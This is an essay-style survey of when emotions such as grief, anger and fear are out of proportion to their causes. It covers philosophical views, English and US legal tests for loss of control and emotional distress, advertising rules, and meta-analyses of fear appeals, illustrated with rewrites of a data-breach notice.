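It is surprisingly hard to explain why not. Na'aman thinks many philosophers assume what he calls the *stability of fitting reasons*, the idea that facts that give you reason for an emotion continue to do so as long as they persist. Her brother's death can't be undone, so on this assumption she has as much reason to grieve as she did at the funeral. Dan Moller accepts something close to this conclusion. He holds that grief remains fitting for as long as we love the person who died, although we may have practical or moral reasons to get over it.

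Anger raises the same problem, as Mason's case of fading resentment showed. Pamela Hieronymi argues that resentment protests a present threat created by a past wrong, so an apology can remove what the resentment was about. Agnes Callard holds that a victim has reason to be angry forever, but can rationally stop caring about the wrong once the wrongdoer has acknowledged it. Neither solution obviously applies when the offender never apologizes. *Fitting Diminishment of Anger* (2023) tries to explain how anger can fittingly diminish even then, by arguing that compassion, as well as anger, is a fitting response to blameworthy behaviour.

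Na'aman instead rejects the assumption of stability. He thinks an emotion has a fitting length as well as a fitting shape and size. A moderately funny joke merits amusement, but not a week of it. Some emotions are "rationally self-consuming": they become less fitting the longer they last, even if their object hasn't changed. The woman's years of grief are a background condition that affects how much grief her brother's death now calls for. They aren't themselves a reason to grieve less, just as her love for him wasn't the reason to grieve. More generally, what it is fitting to feel at a given moment depends on the process the feeling belongs to.

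Howard also starts by observing that anger, grief and regret fade, and seem to do so fittingly. But if a death is grievous exactly when it is fitting to grieve over it, and this death is as grievous as before, then the original grief still fits. He thinks practical considerations can make it all right to grieve less, even though the grief remains fitting. The woman has a life to lead, and it would go badly if she kept grieving as she did in the first week.

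Achs and Na'aman's arguments against treating such cases as practical ones seem fairly strong for amusement. Their character Jasmine is still chortling at a friend's quip after a month. We would naturally say that a mild quip merits only brief amusement, and her laughter seems to present it as much funnier than it could possibly be. They also argue that facts about fit can change an attitude directly, whereas practical facts can only motivate us to manage it. When Violet realizes that her blame is making Poppy defensive, she may try to control it, but she doesn't simply stop blaming Poppy for that reason. Grief doesn't usually fade because the bereaved notice that it is inconvenient. Howard could answer that what makes grief fade needn't be what justifies its fading.

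Na'aman still has to explain which processes are fitting, and can't do so just by citing how quickly people tend to recover. Otherwise a person who forgot her brother within a month would be grieving fittingly as long as everyone around her did the same. A simple version of self-consuming grief is also hard to reconcile with grief that returns at full strength on an anniversary. Fritz (2025), in *A Permissive View of Fitting Emotional Change*, argues that both diminished and resurgent grief can fit an unchanged loss. This view best suits a range of fitting intensities, since it lets the minimum drop over time without requiring the maximum to drop as far.

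The disagreement affects how to judge a speaker who revives an old anger. Suppose a politician describes a massacre from forty years ago so vividly that listeners become as angry as they were when it happened. She may be restoring their anger to a level that still fits, if Howard is right, or inflating it, if Na'aman is, even if her description is accurate.

### Present feelings and fitting intensity

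On Na'aman's view, how much you should feel now can depend on what you felt earlier. Some plausible claims seem to imply something stranger, that it depends on how much you feel *now*. Whether you ought to have an emotion depends partly on whether the intensity of its feelings fits, which in turn seems to depend partly on how intense they currently are. But surely whether you ought to feel something at a given intensity can't depend on whether you already do.

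Suppose a colleague makes a rude remark. If it only irritates you, it merits anger of 3. But if you are furious, the remark has ruined your afternoon, and that added harm means it now merits anger of 7. This dependence is a problem because you can't work out how angry you ought to be without knowing how angry you already are and, worse, because being furious is enough to make your fury appropriate.

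One could avoid this circle by not counting the ruined afternoon as part of the offence, or by counting only as much distress as such a remark could be expected to cause. Na'aman's view doesn't create the same circle, because what you have already felt is settled by the time you ask what to feel next. Whichever solution is best, the online shop shouldn't be able to defend an alarming notice by arguing that the breach was terrible because its customers are terrified, since the notice is what terrified them, even if they really are badly off as a result.

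### Love, ambition and forgiveness

Pettigrove thinks philosophers have been wrong to demand proportion, at least if it means our attitudes should track the value of their objects. Good parents don't love a ten-year-old more than her four-year-old sibling because she has more developed skills and sensibilities, and they love their babies before they know anything about them. To illustrate love that did track value, he imagines a mother at the door telling her daughter to do well today, because otherwise she will have to love her less.

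If parents respond to what a child could become, as a defender might say, they would have to love a baby who will die within a year less than a healthy one, and most parents' love should dwindle as their children's possible futures narrow. A defender could instead say that every human being has infinite value, but then the principle no longer explains why we should treat honest people better than liars, which is part of what its supporters wanted it to explain.

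Ambition and forgiveness raise similar doubts. Pettigrove's Joan spends her career on medieval Welsh literature because it fascinates her, though she could arguably have done something worthier. When she retires, her colleagues praise her passion without asking whether the Mabinogion warranted thirty years of it. People who forgive often give up more anger than the offender's apology gives them reason to.

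Pettigrove still gives proportion a role. He thinks something has gone wrong if a woman loves a cup of coffee as much as her child, or if a student devotes his life to building the world's largest ball of twine. He considers a threshold that an object must reach to merit a given attitude and a ceiling above which it calls for a more intense one, which is close to the range described above. But he thinks this leaves out what the person contributes, since a parent's love comes partly from who the parent is. *Commentary on Glen Pettigrove's 'What Virtue Adds to Value'* (2022) contrasts his view with Aristotle's less radical position, on which practical wisdom always takes account of overall value but is not a mere calculation.

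All of Pettigrove's main examples involve being more generous than the object merits. The parent loves more, the scholar is more devoted and the victim is less angry. None involves someone who is rightly more frightened than a danger merits or angrier than an offence merits. His argument is therefore stronger against the view that we must always feel as much anger as an offence deserves than against the view that we shouldn't feel more. It also concerns long-standing attachments at least as much as episodes of emotion. A father may love his daughter without measure and still overreact when she scrapes her knee.

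### Adam Smith's spectator

In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith proposed judging how much emotion an object merits by asking whether an impartial spectator could go along with the emotion. The spectator imagines being in the other person's situation and notices how much he would feel. If the person's grief or anger is far stronger than the spectator can share, it is excessive. Smith knew that spectators feel less than the people they watch, and thought that sufferers therefore learn to lower their passions to a level others can share. People can also apply the test to themselves by imagining how their anger would look to someone with no stake in the quarrel.

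The method allows for a range of fitting amounts, since a spectator may be able to go along with several strengths of anger. It can also account for closeness, because the spectator imagines losing his own brother, not hearing about the death of a stranger. (The law's "reasonable person" resembles Smith's spectator.) But the method doesn't explain what makes an amount fitting. If the spectator is angry because the offence merits anger, his anger helps us detect that merit but doesn't explain it.

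Its main weakness is that spectators may share a bias. Suppose the worried customer asks her neighbours whether she is overreacting, and they all shop at the same store and received the same six texts about the breach. They have nothing to gain from her worry, but they will probably tell her it is justified. Impartiality removes distortions that come from a personal stake, but not those that everybody has absorbed from the same source. More information does not necessarily help either. People who consider a minority's suffering less important may know exactly what happened to one of its members and still feel too little about it.

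Comparisons can sometimes expose a shared bias. One could describe the same injury to two groups of spectators, changing only who suffered it, and see whether their anger differs. If it does, at least one group is feeling the wrong amount, unless the victim's identity affects how serious the offence is. But this only works for biases that affect the two cases differently. If both groups overreact or underreact to the same degree, their anger will still match.

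## How law judges whether an emotional response is proportionate

Courts sometimes have to decide whether an emotion was too strong, even when the answer is unclear. A jury has to convict a defendant of murder or a lesser crime, and a judge has to admit or exclude a gruesome photograph. Legislators and judges have therefore replaced the open question of how much emotion something warrants with narrower ones. The most detailed tests concern people who kill in anger or fear.

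### Loss of control in England and Wales

Murder carries a mandatory life sentence in England and Wales. Under sections 54 to 56 of the *Coroners and Justice Act 2009*, a killer who lost self-control may be guilty of manslaughter instead, which leaves the sentence to the judge. The defence replaced an older one called provocation, and has three requirements:

- the killing resulted from the defendant's loss of self-control
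- the loss of self-control had a "qualifying trigger"
- somebody of the same sex and age, with normal tolerance and self-restraint and in the defendant's circumstances, might have reacted similarly

The trial judge puts the defence to the jury only if a reasonable jury could accept it on the evidence. The prosecution then has to disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

Losing self-control means losing the ability to act on considered judgement or to reason normally. The loss need not be sudden, but a "considered desire for revenge" rules out the defence. In *R v William Cosier* (2026), a Court of Appeal case, Cosier took a knife from a pub kitchen and went outside to confront a man, who shot him with a BB gun. Cosier stabbed the man once, killing him. He never claimed to have lost control, and the judges treated his deliberate conduct before and after the stabbing as evidence that he hadn't.

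Under this requirement, the defence fails if the defendant's emotion was too weak to overcome his self-control. In the Court of Appeal's *Dawes & Ors v R* (2013), the Lord Chief Justice observed that even serious anger doesn't often amount to loss of control.

The strength of an emotion is also hard to infer from what somebody did. The case note *Homicide* (2024) discusses Turner, who stabbed his wife 68 times. His trial judge apparently took the number of blows to suggest that he was in control. In another case, an expert witness thought that a single stab wound indicated control. The note argues that Turner's ferocity was at least some evidence that he had lost control, since most people are more likely to be that violent when they have. The Court of Appeal ordered a retrial.

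Something done or said can meet the trigger requirement if it created "circumstances of an extremely grave character" and gave the defendant a justifiable sense of being seriously wronged. The defendant's own opinion doesn't settle either point. According to the Judiciary of England and Wales' summary of *Dawes, Hatter, Bowyer v R*, the requirement would have little purpose if he only had to say that the circumstances were extremely grave to him. One of the three defendants, Mark Hatter, had killed a woman who was leaving him. His trial judge kept the defence from the jury partly because the end of a relationship falls far short of this standard.

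The other trigger is fear of serious violence from the victim against the defendant or another identified person. The Act does not require this fear to be justifiable, so at this stage it treats fear more leniently than anger. A defendant whose fear was unreasonable could still fail the comparison with a person of normal tolerance and self-restraint.

### Which traits count

That comparison depends on which of the defendant's traits the jury should assume the normal person shares. In 2000 a majority of the House of Lords held that the jury could include traits that affected his general ability to control himself. The Privy Council rejected this approach in 2005, and Parliament did the same in the *Coroners and Justice Act 2009*. The jury now considers all the defendant's circumstances except those that are relevant only because they affect his general tolerance or self-restraint. According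 to the Act's explanatory notes, the jury can consider that the victim had abused the defendant, but not that the defendant has a short temper.

A jury may be allowed to consider one effect of a defendant's trait but not another. The Court of Appeal's *Rejmanski, R v* (2017) endorsed an example from an earlier trial. If a man's personality disorder makes him lose his temper at the slightest provocation, the jury must ignore that effect. But if the disorder once led him to attempt suicide, and his victim taunted him about the attempt, the jury can consider how much worse the taunt was for him than for somebody else.

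This is close to the distinction between Azalea, whose allergy makes peanuts dangerous to her, and a man who flies into a rage at every slight. Her allergy changes what she is facing, whereas his temper only changes how he responds. People whose disorders impair their self-control may have a separate defence of diminished responsibility, which doesn't require anyone to find their anger proportionate.

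The word "reaction" is harder to interpret. Turner's trial judge said that a tolerant person would not stab a partner 68 times. The Court of Appeal replied that the Act refers to a *similar* reaction, so the question was whether such a person might have stabbed her at all. *Homicide* points out that a jury could read "similar" even more broadly, to cover any violence. In describing *R v KW*, the barristers' chambers 5KBW say the question is very hard when the violence is extreme, and complain that the appeal judges have given little help with it.

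Whichever reading is right, the comparison concerns what the defendant did at least as much as what he felt. Someone with normal self-restraint might feel as furious as Turner but leave the house. If a jury rejects the defence, nobody can tell whether it thought his fury was too great or found the fury understandable but not the killing.

### Extreme emotional disturbance

Some US states still use the older "heat of passion" defence. *The Heat of Passion and Blameworthy Reasons to Be Angry* (2018) notes that others refer to extreme emotional disturbance, a phrase associated with the Model Penal Code. The American Law Institute wrote the code as a model for state legislatures. Section 210.3, in H2O's *Model Penal Code (MPC) Article 210 (Criminal Homicide)*, reduces murder to manslaughter if the killer acted under an "extreme mental or emotional disturbance" that has a reasonable explanation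 or excuse. The jury judges reasonableness from the viewpoint of a person in the killer's situation, taking the facts as the killer believed them to be.

In *State v. Dumlao* (1986), the Intermediate Court of Appeals of Hawaii explains the problem the code's drafters wanted to fix. Under the older test, jurors had to decide when a reasonable person would be provoked into killing. The legal scholar Glanville Williams had found this absurd, since a reasonable person presumably doesn't commit serious crimes. Under the code, jurors decide whether there is a reasonable explanation for the *disturbance*, so they no longer have to imagine a reasonable person killing someone.

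| | Loss of control | Extreme emotional disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity of the trigger | Extremely grave circumstances, fear of serious violence, or both | No separate requirement, but it affects whether the explanation is reasonable |
| Strength of the reaction | Actual loss of self-control, and a reaction that a normal person might have shared | The disturbance must be extreme |
| Traits that count | Sex, age and circumstances, but not general tolerance or self-restraint | The killer's "situation", which the code leaves open |

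The code is ambiguous about size. There may be a reasonable explanation for why a man was upset but not for why he was *that* upset, and a juror could read the code as requiring either one. The American Law Institute's commentary partly clarifies the term "situation", which includes blindness and extreme grief but not an assassin's idiosyncratic moral values.

In *People v. Casassa* (1980), the New York Court of Appeals set out an influential way to apply the test. Victor Casassa had killed a neighbour who rejected him after a few casual dates. Under the court's approach, the judge or jury takes the situation as the defendant perceived it, however inaccurately, and then asks whether the explanation for his disturbance was reasonable. Casassa's defence failed because the trial court found his reaction so peculiar to him that it couldn't count as reasonable.

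New York's test treats mistakes about facts very differently from mistakes about how much they matter. If a customer wrongly believes that an intruder stole her password, the test measures her alarm as if the password really were stolen. Another customer might know that the intruder took only email addresses and still be extremely upset, but she has no false belief to appeal to. The test therefore measures emotion against the situation as the person believes it to be, rather than as it is. This is more forgiving than requiring good evidence, because the mistaken belief need not be reasonable.

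The line is harder to draw when a disorder produces the beliefs. Vidado Dumlao was pathologically jealous and suspected his wife of sleeping with her own brothers. One night, after a look from one of them made him suspicious, he came out of his bedroom with a gun. He testified that another brother rushed at him with a knife. Dumlao fired, and the shot killed his mother-in-law. The Intermediate Court of Appeals of Hawaii held that he was entitled to have a jury consider the defence even if the evidence for it was weak, but it didn't hold that his explanation was reasonable.

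In England, Dumlao's disorder could not have lowered the standard of self-restraint expected of him. Hawaii's wording has also become stricter. The version that applied to Dumlao referred to the viewpoint of "a person" in his situation, while the Hawaii State Legislature's current *§707-702 Manslaughter* refers to "a reasonable person".

### The force of an emotion and the reasons for it

In "Two Conceptions of Emotion in Criminal Law" (1996), Dan Kahan and Martha Nussbaum contrast two ways the law can treat emotion. On the *mechanistic* conception, an emotion is a force that can push someone into acting, and the law should be lenient when the force was hard to resist. On the *evaluative* conception, an emotion expresses a judgement about what matters, and courts can ask whether that judgement was a good one. Kahan and Nussbaum favour the evaluative conception, which they think explains the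 law better, and they think courts should make their evaluations openly.

The English defence requires both a loss of control, which is mostly a matter of the emotion's force, and a justifiable sense of being wronged, which concerns the defendant's reasons. The reasons matter because if force alone counted, the most disproportionate rage would earn the most leniency. This concern appears in an H2O casebook, which includes the question of whether the most perverse killers have the best claim to be under extreme emotional strain.

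Judging the reasons for an emotion is risky because the people judging may have bad standards. American courts came to accept adultery as adequate provocation, and critics object that the law has often treated a man who kills his wife as a "reasonable person." The code's more flexible test did not solve this problem. Victoria Nourse's "Passion's Progress" (1997), a review of US cases, found that reforms modeled on the code let juries hear claims from men whose partners had merely left them or tried to.

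Parliament tried to prevent this by ordering juries to disregard sexual infidelity as a trigger, but this has had limited effect. In *R v Clinton* (2012), a husband said that his wife had described her affairs, taunted him about a suicide website and told him she no longer wanted the children. The trial judge ignored the infidelity and found the rest insufficient. The Court of Appeal disagreed, holding that infidelity can't be a trigger by itself but can be part of the context for other triggers. In Turner's case, the judges also counted his wife's infidelity among the circumstances that a jury could consider.

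The requirement of lost control may disadvantage women in a different way, if jurors expect rage to be sudden and visible. Welsh (2024) describes the case of Penelope Jackson, who stabbed her husband, stabbed him again during her call to the emergency services, and appeared calm. Her defence was loss of control, but the jury convicted her of murder. Calmness is relevant evidence, as it was against Cosier, but it is a poor guide to how angry someone is if the anger has built up over decades. Crimeline's *Sally Challen* (2019) reports that in the appeal of Challen, who had killed her controlling husband, an expert explained that feeling trapped can fuel powerful rage.

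Kahan and Nussbaum can reply that people can only argue about a bad standard once it is in the open. A judge who says that an irresistible force overcame a husband is also assuming something about which losses justify losing control. This seems right, but openness doesn't guarantee a better verdict, because jurors may share a prejudice. Adam Smith's test has the same problem when the spectator it has to rely on is biased.

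Degree also matters at sentencing. The appellant in Crimeline's *Daicov* (2019) had succeeded in reducing murder to manslaughter, but complained that the judge had called his trigger "short-lived and of low measure" when setting the sentence. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, reports concerns in *Law of homicide* (2026) that women who kill abusive men receive disproportionately long minimum terms. It has also proposed a new verdict of "murder with a partial defence", for which a life sentence would be the maximum but not mandatory. It plans to publish proposals on the defences themselves in summer 2027.

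### Exaggerated distress in civil claims

When a plaintiff seeks compensation for emotional distress, civil courts must decide whether the distress was severe enough. The Restatement (Second) of Torts is the American Law Institute's influential summary of the law on civil wrongs. Under section 46, a person is liable for intentionally or recklessly causing severe emotional distress by extreme and outrageous conduct. The distress must be so severe that no reasonable person could be expected to endure it, and the official comments cite its intensity and duration as evidence of severity.

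The comments also exclude "exaggerated or unreasonable" distress, so the plaintiff must have suffered a great deal, but not more than the conduct warranted. This is one of the few places where the law explicitly treats an emotion as out of proportion to its cause.

An exception applies if the defendant knew that the plaintiff was unusually susceptible. Suppose a man locks a colleague in a cupboard as a joke, knowing that she has severe claustrophobia. She may recover damages for terror that most people wouldn't feel. His knowledge makes him responsible for her terror without making it any more proportionate to the danger. A similar argument could apply to a speaker who chooses a frightening message because he knows that his listener is easily frightened.

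### Emotion in the courtroom

Courts also try to control the emotions of the people deciding a case. Rule 403 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence allows a judge to exclude relevant evidence if a danger such as unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof. The rule's drafters defined unfair prejudice as an undue tendency to suggest a decision on an improper basis, commonly an emotional one.

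An emotion can be improper in this sense even if it is the right size. A juror who sees photographs of a murdered child may feel as much horror as the murder merits. But her horror doesn't bear on whether the defendant is the murderer, and it may make her less careful about the evidence that does. She is like Jill, whose reasonable anxiety about layoffs had nothing to do with where to spend the holidays.

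The US Supreme Court considered a more extreme case in *Andrew v. White* (2025). At Brenda Andrew's trial for murdering her husband, Oklahoma prosecutors introduced extensive evidence about her sex life, her clothes and her failings as a wife and mother. The jury convicted her and sentenced her to death. The Supreme Court held that its precedents had already established that the Constitution forbids evidence so unduly prejudicial that it makes a trial fundamentally unfair. It sent the case back to the appeals court to decide whether the evidence had made Andrew's trial fundamentally unfair. This standard is harder to meet than Rule 403, and it concerns the fairness of the whole trial. Neither standard requires anyone to find out how angry or disgusted the jurors were.

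Sentencing hearings leave more room for emotion. In 2021 Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey during a road-rage incident in Arizona. At the sentencing in May 2025, Pelkey's family played an AI-generated video in which a likeness of Pelkey forgave Horcasitas in words his sister had written. The judge praised the video and imposed ten and a half years for manslaughter, a year more than prosecutors had requested. Horcasitas's lawyer filed a notice of appeal within hours and suggested that the appeal judges would probably consider whether the judge had relied on the video improperly.

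It isn't clear that the video lengthened the sentence, since its message was forgiveness and Pelkey's relatives had separately asked for the maximum. The question of proportion is whether a lifelike Pelkey aroused more sympathy than his sister would have by reading the same words aloud. If so, the extra sympathy may have brought the judge closer to appreciating the loss, as with Noggle's vivid description of starving children, or it may have exceeded what the loss merited.

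### Rules for persuaders

Rule 4.2 of the UK's advertising code prohibits marketers from causing fear or distress without a justifiable reason, and even justified fear or distress should not be "excessive". An older edition was more precise, requiring that the fear an advertisement was likely to arouse should not be disproportionate to the risk. Television advertising has a separate code with a similar rule.

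The Advertising Standards Authority, which applies both codes, decides what is excessive. In 2007 it partly upheld complaints about a Department of Health campaign that showed smokers with fish hooks through their mouths, because some of the advertisements were likely to frighten and distress children. It rejected complaints about a 2008 television advertisement for the children's charity Barnardo's that repeated scenes of domestic violence and drug-taking. The authority accepted that the advertisement was upsetting, but thought its aim justified the strong images and its scheduling was appropriate.

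Smoking is dangerous enough to merit considerable fear, so the hooks may not have exaggerated the danger to an adult smoker. The problem was that other people would see them too. A good cause can justify distressing people, but that doesn't show their distress is proportionate. The regulator considers proportion together with usefulness and the protection of children, which is sensible but makes its rulings weak evidence about proportion alone.

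The EU's AI Act has no comparable rule about excessive fear. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour. The prohibition applies only if the system appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

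The European Commission's 2025 guidelines give the example of a system that uses background sounds or images to increase anxiety until people act in seriously harmful ways. They also list intensity among the factors relevant to whether harm is significant, but they mean the intensity of the harm, not of the emotion compared with its object. A chatbot that made a million people twice as worried as the facts warranted would not break this rule if their decisions stayed the same. If they each bought an overpriced security subscription, the chatbot could break the rule only if the harm was significant.

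### Thresholds without a scale

Most of these tests mark a threshold with a word such as "extreme", "severe", "excessive" or "significant", and leave somebody to judge whether a case has crossed it. The homicide and civil tests also rely on an imagined ordinary person. This is a reasonable way to reach a verdict when anger can't be measured in units, and it can settle clear cases even though the threshold is vague.

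None of the tests measures how strong an emotion was, how strong it should have been, or how much of the difference came from how the facts were presented. Suppose customers of the online shop complained that its breach notice had terrified them. A regulator could decide that the notice was excessive by reading it. To find out how much fear the wording added, the regulator would have to compare these customers with similar ones who had received the same facts in a plainer notice, and none of these rules requires that comparison.

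## How a message makes an emotion too large

A message can inflate an emotion by making people believe that something is worse than it is. The writer can overstate how severe, likely, deliberate or lasting a harm is. A message can also inflate attention and urgency without changing those beliefs, as the shop's repeated texts about its breach did. Loaded words, images, deadlines and reminders of old grievances can have the same effect.

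### Two ways to rewrite the breach notice

The online shop's plain notice might read:

> Yesterday an intruder copied a file of our customers' email addresses. The file contained nothing else. You may receive more junk mail, or fraudulent messages that appear to come from us. Please don't click on links in them.

A writer could inflate it through belief:

> Yesterday a criminal **singled you out** and stole **your bank details**. He **will** use them to empty your account, and **nothing you do now can undo the damage**.

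Each phrase in bold changes a different belief. "Singled you out" implies an intention that wasn't there, since the intruder copied the whole file without choosing anyone. "Your bank details" exaggerates the harm, "will" exaggerates its likelihood, and the final phrase makes the harm seem permanent.

Another writer could keep every fact in the plain notice and work on attention:

> **As you read this, a stranger has your email address.** Yesterday an intruder **ransacked** our customer file and copied the addresses, though nothing else. You may receive more junk mail, or fraudulent messages that appear to come from us. Please don't click on links in them. **An airline, a bank and a hospital have also lost customers' data this year. Read our advice before midnight. This is reminder three of six.**

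The opening makes an ordinary fact feel like an emergency, and "ransacked" makes copying a file sound violent. The other breaches are unrelated, but mentioning them brings back earlier worries and adds them to the new one. A photograph of a hooded figure at a keyboard would also add to the worry.

The midnight deadline, like "Act now", may also affect what readers believe. Old grievances may do the same. If all four breaches had happened at this shop, they would suggest that it was careless, and customers might be right to be angrier with it.

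*When information security depends on font size* describes an experiment on similar warnings. A conspicuous warning with a strong threat aroused more fear and a stronger intention to take precautions than an inconspicuous one with a mild threat. The groups didn't differ significantly in how vulnerable they felt, which is weak evidence that fear rose without much change in belief. It is weak because the warnings' design and threat varied together, the researchers dropped their measure of perceived severity as unreliable, and the difference in vulnerability only just missed the usual cut-off for significance (F = 2.29, with a cut-off of about 2.4).

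### Catastrophizing

People can also inflate their own emotions. *Catastrophizing* means treating the worst possible outcome as the expected one, or a bad outcome as unbearable. According to *Pain catastrophizing in rheumatic diseases*, the psychotherapists Albert Ellis and later Aaron Beck described it as a harmful style of thinking in people with anxiety and depression. Researchers on pain then developed ways to measure it. An early questionnaire covered only helplessness, so Sullivan and colleagues devised the broader Pain Catastrophizing Scale, which has three parts. The protocol for *A virtual reality intervention for fear of movement for Veterans* gives sample items for each:

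- *Magnification* is exaggerating how threatening the pain is ("I become afraid that the pain will get worse").
- *Rumination* is being unable to stop thinking about it ("I keep thinking about how much it hurts").
- *Helplessness* is believing one can't influence it ("There is nothing I can do to reduce the intensity of the pain").

Patients rate how often they have each of 13 such thoughts, from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("all the time"), for a total between 0 and 52.

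Magnification and helplessness mostly concern belief, while rumination concerns attention. A message can encourage all three. The phrase "your bank details" magnifies the breach, six reminders keep customers thinking about it, and the statement "nothing you do now can undo the damage" makes them feel helpless.

However, a high score doesn't show that somebody's distress is too great, because the scale measures how often people have these thoughts, not whether the thoughts are true. A patient with an incurable and worsening disease may be right to expect more pain. Likewise, a reader can't tell whether a message that predicts something terrible is catastrophizing without knowing how likely that outcome is.

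### Chains of harm

A writer can make a remote harm seem close by running several uncertain steps together. Suppose that 30 percent of the shop's customers will receive a convincing fraudulent email, that 20 percent of those who receive one will type their password into a fake website, and that 10 percent of those who do so will lose money from their bank accounts. (The figures are invented.) A customer's chance of losing money in this way is

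0.30 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.006, or 0.6 percent.

Out of 1,000 customers, 300 get the email, 60 give away a password and 6 lose money. Multiplying the percentages is correct because each one applies only to people who reached the previous step.

Suppose the notice reads: "They will write to you, you will click, and your money will be gone." A customer who believes this treats a 0.6 percent chance as a certainty, which makes the loss seem about 167 times as likely as it is. Treating only the first step as certain would raise the estimate to 2 percent, and treating the first two as certain would raise it to 10 percent. A more careful writer could replace each "will" with "can". Every statement would then be true, but readers would have to guess the odds, and some would guess far too high.

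If the typical loss is £500, the average loss per customer is £3. Fear that would suit the certain loss of £500 is clearly too strong, though a customer needn't feel exactly as she would about losing £3, since nobody has shown that warranted fear is proportional to expected loss.

Strong fear can be proportionate even when the probability of harm is low. Imagine a boiler with a 30 percent chance of leaking carbon monoxide this winter. If it leaks, there is a 20 percent chance that the gas will reach the bedrooms at night, and if it does, a 10 percent chance that it will kill someone. Together, these give about a 1 in 167 chance of a death in the family, which warrants strong fear, at least until somebody repairs the boiler. An engineer who says "This boiler could kill you" isn't exaggerating. If he said that it *would* kill them, he would be misinforming the family, but their fear might still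 be roughly the right size.

### Whether stronger fear persuades more

Most of the evidence on strong emotional appeals concerns fear. A *fear appeal* is a message that tries to frighten people into following its advice. In *Appealing to Fear*, a meta-analysis of 127 articles, Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015) compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a milder message, a neutral one or none. The analysis covered 248 separate samples and 27,372 people.

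On average, frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour towards the advice by 0.29 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35). This small effect puts the average person who saw a frightening message ahead of about 61 percent of the comparison group. The messages raised fear much more, by about one standard deviation in the 71 samples that measured it.

Some conditions made the messages more persuasive. The average effect was

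- 0.43 if the message assured people that the advice would work or that they could follow it, and 0.21 if it didn't
- 0.43 for one-off actions such as getting vaccinated, and 0.21 for repeated ones such as exercising
- 0.39 if the message stressed both how severe the harm was and how susceptible the audience was to it, and 0.12 if it stressed neither.

Messages also worked better on audiences with more women.

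Bigsby and Albarracín (2022) looked more closely at the reassurance in a later meta-analysis, *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*. Across 158 comparisons and 19,736 people, they found a similar average effect of 0.31 on intentions and behaviour. Telling people that the recommended action works made fear appeals more persuasive, but telling them that they were capable of doing it made no clear difference. Albarracín worked on both meta-analyses and they share many studies, so the similar average isn't independent confirmation. Only one study varied the two kinds of reassurance separately, so the contrast between them is less certain than the average.

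An older theory predicts that persuasion rises with fear and then falls, because very frightening messages make people stop listening. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested this using the 21 samples in which researchers had compared at least three levels of fear. Highly frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones (d = −0.05), and Tannenbaum and colleagues concluded that the benefit of adding fear probably levels off. But the confidence interval runs from −0.34 to 0.24, so a meaningful gain or loss is still possible.

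An article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) concludes instead that threat appeals will probably become more effective as the fear they arouse intensifies. It cites *How Scary Are Threat Appeals?* (Dillard and Li, 2020), which addresses the worry that experimenters never frighten people enough to reach the point where more fear makes a message less effective. Dillard and Li found that experimental messages aroused about as much fear as real events such as wars and hurricanes. If so, a downturn should have shown up by now. This is a good reason to doubt that strong fear usually backfires, but a weaker reason to think that its benefits keep growing. The finding is also rather alarming because it suggests that a message can frighten people as much as a disaster does, though fear is difficult to compare across such different studies.

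How fear changes over time may matter as well as its peak. In *Threat appeals and persuasion* (2016), fear that rose and then fell predicted a change in people's intention to floss, while a flatter course did not. *Threat Appeals* (2017) studied 259 people's responses to a message about colon screening. People who felt more fear were more persuaded, but within each person the relationship between fear and persuasion was an inverted U. A persuader might therefore do best by frightening people and then offering them relief.

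### Comparing belief and attention

The meta-analyses of fear appeals don't distinguish the two ways of inflating fear. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) allows a rough comparison because it reanalyses 30 meta-analyses of experiments that compared two versions of a message. It leaves out Tannenbaum and colleagues' average because that average mixes comparisons with milder messages and comparisons with no message. The effects in the table are correlations (r), and the prediction interval is the range in which the result of a new, similar study would probably fall.

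| Difference between the two versions | Studies | Average r | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| More severe harm | 55 | 0.12 | −0.11 to 0.33 |
| More vulnerable audience | 32 | 0.16 | −0.25 to 0.52 |
| More vivid presentation | 37 | 0.15 | −0.17 to 0.44 |
| Identifiable victim | 41 | 0.05 | −0.17 to 0.27 |
| Pictures added to text | 20 | 0.06 | −0.24 to 0.34 |
| More intense language | 15 | 0.02 | −0.20 to 0.23 |

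Describing a harm as worse or more likely to affect the audience changes what people believe, while the other differences mostly affect attention. Vivid descriptions were about as persuasive as describing the harm as worse or as more likely, but intense language barely helped. A detailed picture of someone reading a customer's email may therefore work better for the shop than the word "ransacked". These figures measure persuasion, though, so intense language could still raise fear without changing what people do. The more severe descriptions also weren't necessarily exaggerated.

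The prediction intervals also qualify Tannenbaum and colleagues' claim that there are no identified circumstances in which fear appeals backfire. None of the conditions they tested had a reliably negative average effect, but a particular frightening message may still do worse than a milder one. O'Keefe and Hoeken's interval for strong versus weak threats runs from −0.40 to 0.55.

### The incentive to inflate

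A persuader who counts only sales, votes or vaccinations has a reason to frighten people at least moderately. He has much less reason to ask whether their fear fits. In these experiments, a message that terrifies people about a trivial risk scores just as well as one that alerts them to a grave one, provided that equally many people follow the advice. If the shop tested several notices and kept whichever sold the most security subscriptions, it could end up with an inflated notice without anybody having decided to exaggerate. (Systems that rank posts by engagement, and language models optimized to persuade, may face a similar pressure.)

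If Tannenbaum and colleagues are right that the benefit levels off, the shop gains little by moving from moderate fear to terror. But "moderate" in an experiment only means more frightening than the weakest message and less frightening than the strongest, so even moderate fear may be out of proportion to a leaked email address.

The evidence on reassurance also gives the shop an incentive to say that its subscription works. The shop has no commercial reason to add that ignoring suspicious links is free and would remove most of the danger, even though customers who knew this would have less to fear.

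Exaggeration carries risks for persuaders. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025), a meta-analysis of resistance to persuasion, found that anger was associated with less persuasion (r = −0.23), although people who already disagree with a message may be quicker to get angry at it. Fear may change minds more than behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found only one study that measured whether people got vaccinated, and in that study adding a fear appeal made no difference. If that result is typical, some campaigns may frighten people without making them safer.

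### Vivid language and indifferent audiences

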